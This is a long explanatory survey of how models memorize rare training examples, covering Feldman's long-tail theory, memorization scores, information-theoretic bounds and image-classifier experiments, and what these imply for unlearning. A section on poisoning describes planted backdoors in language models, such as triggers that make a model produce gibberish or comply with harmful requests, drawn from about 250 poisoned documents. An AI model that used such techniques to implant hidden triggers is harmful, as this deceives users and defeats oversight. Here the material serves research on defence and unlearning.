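# Memorization of rare training examples: what it implies for unwanted behaviours, data poisoning and unlearning

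## Memorization, rare examples and the question they raise

A machine-learning model memorizes a training example when its behaviour on that example depends on having had it in the training data. Work since 2019 has found that real data contain many cases that occur only once or twice, and that a model that doesn't learn them will tend to get similar cases wrong later. This complicates the view, often presented in textbooks, that memorization is the opposite of learning a general rule. It also raises a safety problem. If a model has to learn from a single unusual example, what stops it from learning from a single bad one? The answer matters for removing harmful behaviours from a model, protecting it against tampered data, and making it forget something.

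### Training data, test data and the long tail

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model makes few mistakes on a fixed collection of examples, the training set. In a classification task, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "heron". Developers want the model to perform well on new photographs, so they hold back a second collection, the test set, and count the model's mistakes there. A model generalizes to the extent that it does well on data outside its training set. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out in *SoK* that generalization strictly concerns everything the source of the data could produce, and that a test set gives only an estimate. The estimate can be poor for rare cases, since a test set may contain one example of a given rare case or none.

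Suppose a naturalists' club trains an app to recognise birds from its members' photographs, which include thousands of pigeons at a feeder but only one heron in fog, seen from directly below. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses bird pictures in a similar way. The label "bird" covers many species, angles and settings, and each combination forms a subpopulation, a group of similar examples. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data, called the long tail. A training example that is the only one from its subpopulation is called a singleton.

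The foggy heron might be what Feldman calls "atypical", a kind of picture that members will keep sending in, so learning its label would help with later ones. Or it might be an "outlier", a kind that nobody will photograph again, in which case learning it gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell which it is, and Feldman proves, for a mathematical model of long-tailed data, that an algorithm has to memorize both to come close to the best possible accuracy. According to Usynin and colleagues, mislabelled and low-quality examples are also statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

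"Rare" can mean several things, and Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, complain that existing research does not distinguish between them. The club may have few photographs of herons, which is class imbalance. It may have a valid but odd photograph of a pigeon, which is atypicality. Or it may have a pigeon mislabelled "heron", which is noise and the only one of the three that is an error.

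### The memorization score

Feldman's paper also supplies the definition on which much of the later work builds. Take a training set, a training algorithm and one example x. Train many models on the full set. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the models will differ; count how often they give x its label. Then take x out, leave everything else in place, train many models again and count again. The memorization score is the difference:

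mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

"Correct" here means matching the label in the training data, whether or not that label is true.

If 95 of 100 models trained with the foggy heron label it "heron", and only 10 of 100 models trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5, so this one qualifies. For a pigeon at the feeder, the figures might be 0.99 and 0.98, a score of 0.01, because models trained without that photograph still learn from thousands of other pigeons. A finished model will usually label both photographs correctly, so finding the difference requires a comparison with models trained without them.

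*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can fit that label during training, but a model trained without the photograph would not call the cat a chair, so the score is close to its maximum of 1. The useful heron example also scores high, because the score measures how much a prediction depends on one example, not whether that dependence is useful.

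Separating the two requires measuring how an example affects predictions on *other* examples, a quantity that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss under the name cross-influence. The subtraction is the same, except that the models now classify a different picture. Including the heron should improve predictions on other foggy herons, while including the mislabelled cat should help with nothing and may make some predictions worse. Measuring this takes other foggy herons with reliable labels, which are scarce by definition.

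Averaged over a training set, and over many draws of that set, the score also equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, apart from a negligible correction for training on one example fewer. A classifier that gets 100% of its training set right and 80% of its test set right therefore has an average score of about 0.20. Memorization is still different from overfitting, the point in training at which performance on unseen data starts to get worse, because memorizing the heron can raise accuracy on new pictures. Usynin and colleagues also treat the two as distinct.

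### Three things called memorization

The score concerns label memorization, in which a model predicts a training example's label correctly only because that example was in its training data. Much of the public discussion is instead about verbatim memorization, in which a language model (a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word) can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. In a third, mostly theoretical line of research, researchers measure how much information about the dataset a model contains.

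A model's ability to produce a text doesn't prove that it memorized the text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that a model can print the correct sum of two numbers even if that sum was never in its training data. A model will also usually repeat a sentence when told to, wherever the sentence came from. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore call for comparing the probability a model gives a training passage with the probabilities it gives comparable passages that cannot have been in the training data, such as encyclopedia entries written after the data were collected. These other passages set a threshold, and a training passage counts as memorized only if its probability exceeds that threshold. A result below the threshold is inconclusive, because a model may encode a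 passage that no prompt reliably brings out. Cooper and colleagues use the word "extraction" only when prompting does bring the passage out.

Verbatim memorization can occur with almost no label memorization. For example, a model may well recite a software licence that appears in ten thousand training documents, yet removing one of those documents would change almost nothing, so its with-minus-without score would be near zero. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates such a score for language models under the name counterfactual memorization, which is the average accuracy on a text across models trained on random subsets of the data that contain it, minus the average across models trained on subsets that do not.

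The licence is a fairly typical case. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) attributes verbatim memorization largely to heavy duplication and overfitting, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the texts that language models memorize as "neither long-tail nor noisy". That description is too sweeping as a general rule, since the field also has a term, k-eidetic memorization, for strings that occur in at most k training examples but that the right prompt can still extract. A finding about widely copied text is a poor guide to what happens to text that appears only once.

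The information sense needs a little mathematics. Let X be the dataset, M the trained model, and H a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information between data and model is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M),

the amount by which examining the model reduces one's uncertainty about the data. Some of this is exactly what training is for, since a model that can recognise herons must contain information about herons. To isolate the rest, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, imagine an observer who already has a complete description P of the source of the data but has not looked at the dataset. They ask how much the model would still tell this observer:

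I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P).

The remaining information is specific to the dataset, such as the branches behind the heron or the digits of somebody's telephone number. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) average this quantity over possible sources and call the result excess data memorization. Morris and colleagues adapt the idea to a single model and a single text. They measure how many bits the trained model saves when encoding the text, beyond what a good reference model already saves, and call this unintended memorization.

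A result about one of these does not carry over to another without further argument. A label chosen from ten classes contains at most about 3.3 bits, and a photograph contains far more, so a proof that a model must memorize a label does not show that anyone could rebuild the photograph. Brown and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work. Their theorems concern information in the model and, they say, do not directly settle whether an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the data. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews this literature and describes data memorization as "highly notion- and representation-dependent".

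Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu offer an argument for applying results about rare groups to language models. A language model is a classifier that picks the next token, which is a word or word fragment. It represents contexts of similar meaning as nearby points, so its data fall into clusters, many with only a few members. Classifying a new point from a rare cluster then resembles recognising a heron in fog. The argument is plausible, but the proofs require the clusters to have a simple mathematical shape, and the paper concedes that real ones may not.

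### Poisoning, backdoors and unwanted behaviour

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choosing. It adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's ordinary performance would suffer and users would become suspicious. Whoever plants a backdoor is therefore creating a rare case on purpose, and an ordinary test set will not reveal the backdoor because it does not contain the trigger.

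In language models, the planted behaviour can be more elaborate than a wrong label. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and reports that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. Feldman's theorem about singletons does not directly describe this case, because 250 documents with a common pattern are not a singleton, even though they are few beside a whole training set.

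"Unwanted behaviour" covers cases as different as a false label on one photograph, a private address recited word for word, gibberish after a trigger, and a harmful answer to a dangerous question. Some of it comes from attackers, and some from honest labelling mistakes or material that happened to be in the data. Some cases, such as a cat labelled as a chair, are errors under any policy. With harmful answers, somebody has to draw a line, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) stress in *Position*. They ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well.

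### Unlearning and the retraining baseline

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain chosen examples. Those examples are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The retraining baseline is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining achieves the goal exactly, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead, and researchers judge them by how close they come to the baseline. Because training is partly random, the formal definitions compare the distribution of models that unlearning produces with the distribution that retraining produces. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical, while approximate unlearning allows them to differ by a stated tolerance.

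By this standard, a model can unlearn an example and still label it correctly. Suppose a club member asks the club to delete one of the feeder pigeon photographs. A model retrained without that photograph would still label it correctly 98% of the time, so a properly unlearned model should too. For the foggy heron, accuracy should fall from 95% to 10%. When the forget set is a single example, the memorization score equals the drop in accuracy that unlearning should cause.

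Removing a behaviour is a different task from deleting listed examples. The forget set is then only a sample of the behaviour, and the target is a model trained without *any* example of it, including those nobody has found. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for this task and call the deletion of listed examples "untraining". Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, reserving "unlearning" for deletion and using terms such as suppression or alignment for the rest. Both groups agree that the two goals need different tests. Suppose an attacker has planted 300 poisoned documents and the developer has found 40. Perfectly deleting the 40 produces a model equivalent to one trained with the other 260 still in the data, and that model may well still have the backdoor.

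## Why accurate learning can require memorizing rare examples

According to textbook theory, developers should limit how closely a model fits its training data, using techniques known as regularization. But Feldman observes that deep networks typically label 95 to 100% of their training examples correctly, even when they label only 50 to 80% of new ones correctly. The same methods reach over 90% accuracy on the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after researchers have replaced all its labels with random ones. Regularization that allows this will not stop a network from fitting mislabelled or unusual pictures. Earlier theorists had shown that such close fitting can be harmless, but in the problems they studied, some algorithm that fitted the data less closely did just as well. Feldman wanted to explain why close fitting might be *necessary*.

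### Feldman's model

The simplest version of the model treats each of N subpopulations as a single point, as though all photographs of herons taken from below in fog were identical. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency or label of any subpopulation in advance.

Each subpopulation's frequency starts as a value picked at random from a list of possible values, called the prior. The picked values are then rescaled to add up to 1. Similarly, the bird club might know that a few kinds of picture are common and thousands are rare, without knowing which are which. The labels come from a separate random draw. The important case is when the labels of other subpopulations do little to predict the label of a given one, so an algorithm needs an example from that subpopulation to do better than guess. Finally, the algorithm receives n labelled examples, each drawn independently from the resulting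 mixture.

An algorithm's error is the chance that its model mislabels a new example, averaged over the frequencies, the labels, the training sets and the algorithm's randomness. Feldman compares this error with the lowest average error that any algorithm could achieve. That minimum can be well above zero, because no algorithm can reliably label a kind of picture that is missing from its training set.

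### What an unlearned singleton costs

A model fits a training example if it gives the example its training label. The main theorem, in the form that concerns singletons, is

average error ≥ optimum + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted).

The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that occur twice, three times and so on, and it holds for each particular training set as well as on average. The price per singleton is

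τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E means the average over its possible values.

The denominator comes from the probability that a subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws. That probability is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), because one draw has to hit the subpopulation, the other n − 1 have to miss it, and the hit can come at any of n places. The factor n would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The numerator contains one more α, the probability that the next draw, a test picture, hits the same subpopulation. The ratio is therefore the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If the model gets that subpopulation wrong, it will be wrong on that share of new pictures.

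The proof is short because the model draws frequencies and labels separately. A singleton's label therefore carries no information about how common its subpopulation is, so each unfitted singleton adds the same amount to the expected error.

Feldman calculates these values for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, while the rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.09/n. Fitting a singleton therefore typically reduces the expected error about five times as much as it would if the singleton came from the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the training examples are singletons. For a task with ten equally common classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and Feldman estimates that an algorithm that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage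 points higher.

Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives 8%, not 7%. Feldman does not explain the difference, but lucky guesses account for it. An algorithm that has not learned a singleton's label and picks one of ten classes at random is wrong 90% of the time, and 90% of 8% is about 7%. With two classes, half the guesses are right, which gives the 4% Feldman reports. The optimal error rate also allows for lucky guesses. About 17% of new pictures come from subpopulations with no training example, and guessing fails on 90% of those, or about 15% of all new pictures.

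Failing to fit one singleton adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the error rate (0.47/50,000). Under the theorem, a photograph that somebody has already identified as bad can therefore be dropped with little loss of accuracy. The error rate rises much more when an algorithm systematically fails to fit singletons.

### One example does not show whether it is useful

Feldman's simplified example with two labels shows why an algorithm would need to learn the useless singletons along with the useful ones. In this example, half of all pictures belong to n/2 "atypical" subpopulations, each with frequency 1/n. The other half belong to n²/2 "outlier" subpopulations, each with frequency 1/n².

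With n = 50,000, the training set will contain about 9,200 singletons from atypical subpopulations and about 25,000 from outlier subpopulations. Compared with guessing, learning the labels of the atypical singletons lowers the error rate by about 9 percentage points, while learning those of the outliers lowers it by about 0.0005 points. An algorithm given the subpopulation frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. But without those frequencies, nothing in the training set distinguishes the two groups, because each of the 34,200 pictures occurred once. The algorithm therefore has to treat them all the same way, and it can get the 9-point improvement only by learning all their labels.

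The same case shows why standard theory advised against memorizing rare examples. Its guarantees make no assumption about how frequencies are distributed, so they must hold even if every singleton is an outlier. Feldman shows that an algorithm tuned to two standard measures that make no such assumption would fit no singletons.

The argument depends on the setting of Feldman's model, where the only evidence about a subpopulation's frequency is how often it occurred. A real photograph can also come with a sender, a date and visible signs of a broken camera. The survey by Li and colleagues describes measurements that might separate valid but atypical examples from noise, such as how much predictions on an example vary across separately trained models. Feldman's proof shows that counting occurrences is not enough, but it doesn't rule out using such measurements.

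### Wrong labels and photographs that never repeat

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. To allow for errors, Feldman introduces a margin, κ. Given everything else in the data, κ is the probability that a singleton's observed label is the true one, minus the probability of the most likely alternative. The added error from not fitting the singleton then becomes κτ₁. Suppose that 20% of labels are replaced by a random pick from all the classes. If nothing else in the data favours any class, κ is 0.8, and the added error in the Zipf example falls from 0.47/n to about 0.38/n. A model that fits singletons will therefore learn some wrong labels, but will still make fewer errors than one that disregards all their labels.

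If somebody mislabels a picture of a pigeon at the feeder as "heron", thousands of other feeder pictures contradict the label, so memorizing it has no benefit and may do harm. A near-optimal algorithm only has to memorize errors in rare examples, where no other example contradicts them.

The margin also depends on where the labels came from. If an attacker had supplied most of the singletons in some region of the data, their labels would no longer be more likely right than wrong, so there would be no good reason to fit them. But an algorithm with no information about the attacker would still fit them.

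Real photographs never repeat exactly, so one could change any model's answers on its exact training pictures alone without noticeably affecting its answers on new pictures. Fitting a training picture is therefore useful only if it changes predictions on similar ones. Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it by a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. When λ₁ = 1, predictions on a singleton and on new pictures from its subpopulation follow the same distribution, and when λ₁ = 0 they may be unrelated. The expected error added by an unfitted singleton becomes λ₁τ₁.

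A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has λ₁ = 1 if the subpopulations form well-separated clusters. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers if the data have very many dimensions (on the order of n² in the worked example). There is no such proof for deep networks, but they have been observed to share some properties with both kinds of classifier. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) later tested the theory on real image data.

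### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem concerns only labels. Brown and colleagues study when a model must store the examples themselves to be accurate, and one of their tasks makes the answer fairly intuitive.

Each example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a small random set of positions, and every other position is a coin flip in each example. The task is to identify the cluster of a new string. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 1,000 clusters, each with 600 fixed positions and one training example. Two strings from the same cluster agree on the 600 fixed positions and on about half of the other 9,400, or roughly 5,300 positions in total. Strings from different clusters agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A model that stores all the training strings and picks the closest match to a new one will therefore nearly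 always find the right cluster.

Suppose the model saves space by keeping only 1,000 positions of each string. A string from the right cluster will match in about 530 of them, and an unrelated one in about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Among the 999 wrong clusters, dozens will match better than the right one by chance.

Storing only the 600 fixed positions would be enough, but the model can't identify them from a single example, so it has to store the coin flips as well. The algorithm can't determine which parts of an example are useful, just as it couldn't determine which examples were useful in the foggy heron case.

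Brown and colleagues prove that this holds for every learning algorithm, whatever its design. On their tasks, any algorithm whose error is within a small constant of the optimum must satisfy

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

The model M must contain at least a fixed fraction of the nd bits in the dataset X, as information specific to that dataset. A learner given P, the complete description of the data source, could write a comparably accurate model in far fewer bits, with a length that grows with the logarithm of d rather than with d.

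Their other task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string. A training example is a noisy copy of the string's beginning, cut off at a random point, and its label is the next symbol. Since a test example may be cut off anywhere, the model might need any symbol in the training example. The result is stronger for this task, because a near-optimal model has to contain all but a vanishing fraction of the information in a large subset of the training examples.

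The team also generated artificial cluster data, trained logistic regression models and neural networks on it, and tried to reconstruct the singletons using only the trained models' outputs. On average they recovered over 97% of the bits. This shows that a simple attack can recover the stored information, at least when the data is built to match the theory.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent. Brown and colleagues admit that this is a big simplification for images or language, where learning about herons can also help with egrets. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful with irrelevant information and the algorithm can't separate them. That seems right to me as a description of the mechanism, though nobody has proved it under conditions general enough to cover real data.

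### How more data reduces the need

Brown and colleagues' lower bound comes entirely from singletons, which makes it fragile. With N equally common subpopulations and N training examples, more than a third of the examples will be singletons. With somewhat more than N log N examples, there will probably be none. The theorem then gives no useful bound, though accurate learning may still require memorization.

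Usually it fades more slowly, according to later work by Feldman with Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu. Feldman and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a new point belongs to a particular cluster or to the background, given n examples from the cluster in d dimensions. They choose the difficulty so that a single example is just enough. The amount of dataset-specific information that an accurate model must contain then depends on the shape of the cluster:

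| Type of cluster | Bits an accurate model must memorize (ignoring constants and logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian: a round cloud of points | d/n |
| Boolean: every position leans slightly towards one value | d/n while n is below about √d; almost none once n exceeds about √d log d |
| Boolean with a few fixed positions, as in Brown and colleagues' task | d/4ⁿ, for n up to about log d |

With d = 10,000, ten examples of a Gaussian cluster reduce the requirement from about 10,000 bits to about 1,000. In the task with fixed positions, five examples reduce it to about 10. The requirement falls faster in that task because the irrelevant positions are coin flips, which are unlikely to land the same way in all five examples, so most of them are easy to spot. In a Gaussian cluster every coordinate is slightly informative and very noisy, and more examples help only by averaging out the noise.

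The proof uses a strong data processing inequality, a tool from information theory. Two examples from the same cluster are only weakly correlated. A model's information about a new example comes entirely from the training examples, so the weak correlation limits it to at most a small fraction ρ of the model's information about the training data. Labelling the new example accurately requires at least about one bit of information about it, so the model must contain at least about 1/ρ bits about its training data. For Gaussian clusters, ρ is about n/d, so this minimum is about d/n bits. A second inequality of the same kind shows that little of this information is about the cluster itself, so most of it is specific to the training examples.

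When the data contain many clusters, the memorization required for each adds up, and clusters with fewer examples require more. With k equally common Gaussian clusters and about k log k examples, hardly any cluster has only one example, but each still requires memorizing about d/log k bits. Memorization in this sense affects things that occur five or ten times as well as things that occur once. For the Gaussian task, the matching bounds mean that collecting more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy.

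### When memorization is not needed

These theorems are sometimes summarized as "learning requires memorization", which is too strong. They apply under conditions that can fail.

The added error τ₁ is substantial only when subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n make up a good share of the data. Conversely, Feldman proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency between 1/(2n²) and a modest multiple of (log n)/n, then ignoring every singleton adds at most 1/n to the error in total. In that case, half the dataset could be singletons and learning them would still barely improve accuracy, because none of their subpopulations is likely to come up again.

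Adding data changes which frequencies count as "around 1/n". Applying Feldman's formula to ten-class Zipf problems of different sizes gives these approximate figures:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Optimal error | Extra error from guessing on singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 15% | 7% |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 2% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 5,000,000 | below 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 9% | 3% |

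If the number of kinds of case is fixed, enough data makes memorizing singletons unnecessary. But if new kinds keep appearing as the dataset grows, as in the last row, a twenty-million-fold increase in data only reduces the error added by not memorizing them from 7% to 3%.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of a shorter tail in a model simple enough to solve. The model is motivated by film reviews. Positive reviews form one group and most negative reviews another, but a few odd negative reviews are full of words of praise and form a third group on the far side of the positive ones. A classifier that draws one straight boundary cannot get all three groups right. If the odd reviews are 10% of the negative ones, its error stays at about 5% or more, however far apart the groups are. A classifier that can give the odd reviews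 their own group can bring its error close to zero. The difference between the two classifiers' errors shrinks as the odd reviews become rarer.

I would not treat this as strong support for Feldman, because the better classifier is told in advance that the third group exists and how large it is. The result is about having room in the model for a rare group, which is weaker than memorizing single examples. Bolatov and colleagues also point out that Feldman's theorem gives only a lower bound on error. It shows that an algorithm that doesn't fit singletons will do worse than the best possible one, but it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm that fits them will do well.

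Memorization is also unnecessary when the algorithm can predict the label from the rest of the data, as it can for the pigeons at the feeder. A simple rule may explain every label in the dataset, but if no feasible computation can find it, the algorithm still has to memorize the labels.

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization, which appears to contradict the claim that accurate learning can require it. They prove that any learning algorithm has a counterpart that does not memorize and has comparable generalization error. The counterpart randomly projects the original model into fewer dimensions and rounds the result.

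But their terms mean something different from Feldman's. They count a model as memorizing if an observer can use it to tell training examples from fresh ones, and they mainly study stochastic convex optimization, a class of problems with bowl-shaped loss functions. More importantly, their "generalization error" is the gap between performance on new data and performance on training data. An algorithm that guesses on every singleton has a small gap because it does badly on rare cases in both sets of data. Feldman's theorem is about the error on new data itself, so I don't think the two results conflict.

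### What this means for large pretrained models

Developers now commonly take a model already trained on a large general dataset (a pretrained model) and adapt it to their own task with a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). If the bird club did this, its starting model might already represent a heron in fog much like any other heron. The club's foggy photograph would then add little, and memorizing it would be unnecessary.

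Some indirect evidence comes from training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. If a task requires memorization, this limit should make the model less accurate. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) reports that the limit lowered a model's score from 65.73 to 24.25 when training started from scratch, but only from 69.46 to 63.19 when it started from the pretrained language model GPT-2. This is consistent with the idea that good representations reduce the need to memorize. But the privacy setting was too loose for its formal guarantee to cap the memorization score, and the noise added in private training can damage a model in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from rare examples.

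Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, because the pretrained model had to learn about foggy herons from its own training data. That data contains an enormous number and variety of cases, so the last row of the table above is probably the better guide. Some facts in it also can't be inferred from the rest. If an obscure painter's date of birth appears on a single web page, general knowledge might narrow it down to a decade or so, but a model that reliably gives the exact date must have memorized it. I expect large models to need less memorization for things that follow patterns and about as much as ever for arbitrary facts. This is an inference, because none of the theorems covers a large language model trained on real text, and nobody has measured τ₁ or the strength of coupling for one.

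τ₁ may also understate the value of rare examples, because it counts only their benefit to new cases from the same subpopulation. A model may also be able to combine things it has seen only once each. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that this can happen in a linear model, where each input is a combination of a few features and some features occur only once in training. The model can handle inputs that combine several of these features even if no training example did.

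Experiments on small neural networks gave a similar result. Each network had to add up the numbers that three images stood for. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were other characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before adding could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if regularization had kept them from memorizing or if they couldn't combine what they had learned.

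Errors also combine. In the linear model, the expected error for a combination of t features, each seen once in training, is at most σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. A mistake in a single memorized example can therefore affect every later case that uses it, including cases that look nothing like the original.

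## What trained networks memorize, and what it contributes

Nobody can check Feldman's theorem directly on real photographs, because they do not come sorted into subpopulations with known frequencies. If the theorem describes real data, though, ordinary networks should memorize a sizeable share of their training examples, and many of the memorized examples should each improve predictions on a few similar new ones. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested both implications on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Other researchers have since repeated part of the test on text and, more recently, looked for memorization in language models.

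### Scoring every example with the same models

Computing the memorization score directly from its definition requires training a separate batch of models for each example left out. With 50,000 examples, estimates accurate to about 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead left out many examples at once by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Each photograph was then in the training data of about 70% of the models, and they estimated its score by comparing the accuracy on it of models trained with and without it. They could use the same models to score every photograph. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on a test picture gives the training photograph's cross-influence on that picture.

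They did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other two datasets. An ImageNet photograph's score therefore comes from comparing about 1,400 models trained with it to about 600 trained without it.

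The method slightly changes what the score measures. Suppose the bird club has two almost identical photographs of a heron in fog. Under the original definition, both score close to zero, because a model trained without one still has the other. When each model trains on a random 70% of the data, the second photograph is missing about 30% of the time, and in those cases a model gets the first right only if it trained on it. Each photograph then scores about 0.3. Feldman and Zhang's cut-offs for a memorized example were 0.25 and 0.3, so their totals can include pictures with one near-duplicate as well as pictures with none.

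They also tried a version 720 times faster, in which they trained one network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. It found 38 CIFAR-100 pictures with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already been trained on every picture and had learned to represent unusual ones much like others of their class. Most of the memorization had therefore happened before the last layer.

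### What the image classifiers memorized

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had memorization scores of 0.3 or more, and about 36% of CIFAR-100's training pictures scored above 0.25. MNIST had far fewer high-scoring images, which fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples. Four different network designs memorized similar sets of CIFAR-100 pictures.

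Feldman and Zhang looked through samples and found that low-scoring pictures were typical of their class, while high-scoring ones were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. They did not count the mislabelled ones, and that number cannot be determined from the scores alone.

Retraining the ImageNet classifier without the memorized 32% of training examples lowered its test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%.

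In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for individual training pictures that helped with individual test pictures. They listed every pair from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
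| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the matched test pictures in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet depended on just one training picture, as one would expect if these were singletons from rare subpopulations. The two pictures in most pairs also look alike to a human. The pairs with the largest effects, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot, so they reflect how people collected the data more than they reflect rare kinds of object. But over 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and these usually showed similar things in unrelated photographs.

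Feldman and Zhang also retrained the CIFAR-100 classifier 100 times without the training pictures in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 matched test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

These pairs cover only a small part of what the networks memorized. On ImageNet, at most 1,641 of roughly 410,000 memorized photographs had a matching test picture. The test set is about one twenty-sixth the size of the training set, so a useful rare photograph could easily lack a match there. Useless outliers and mislabelled photographs could also lack a match, and the experiment does not show how many of the remaining 99% are of each kind.

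### Rare, or just numerous?

Removing a random 32% of ImageNet lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, so about three-quarters of the 3.4-point loss from removing memorized photographs could be due to having fewer photographs. But about a third of the random sample is also memorized, so the comparison is not clean. If losses added up, the memorized photographs in the sample would account for about 1.1 of the 2.6 points and the ordinary ones for the other 1.5. A memorized photograph would then contribute about one and a half times as much to accuracy as an ordinary one.

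This figure is rough because losses do not simply add up, and because the memorized group includes mislabelled photographs, whose removal should improve accuracy. Removing the randomly chosen photographs together lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. This is hard to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's suggestion that most of them contribute nothing, though that may be true of removing any one alone.

The matched pairs are better evidence that rarity matters. Removing at most 1,015 pictures from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy by 2.5 points, while training on a random 70% of the data, which leaves out 15,000 pictures, lowered it by between 3.5 and 4. The number of pictures removed can't explain this by itself. However, the comparison overstates the importance of the 1,015, because Feldman and Zhang selected them for having counterparts in this test set. With a different test set, other memorized pictures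 would have had counterparts, and the 1,015 would have mattered less.

The rarity of examples and the number of rare examples are compatible explanations, and Feldman's theorem relies on both. The image experiments fit that account, since rarity explains why accuracy drops on particular test pictures, and the number of rare examples explains why the drop shows up in overall accuracy.

### Keeping the examples but suppressing memorization

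Feldman's theorem concerns a model that has an example in its training data but does not fit it, whereas removing the example takes away everything the model could have learned from it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to testing the theorem's case. They gave each training picture an arbitrary second label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the picture. Because this label is unrelated to the picture's content, the layer can succeed only if the representation identifies the individual picture. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of these labels correctly. They then penalized the network during training when the extra layer succeeded, which pushed the network towards features that many pictures share.

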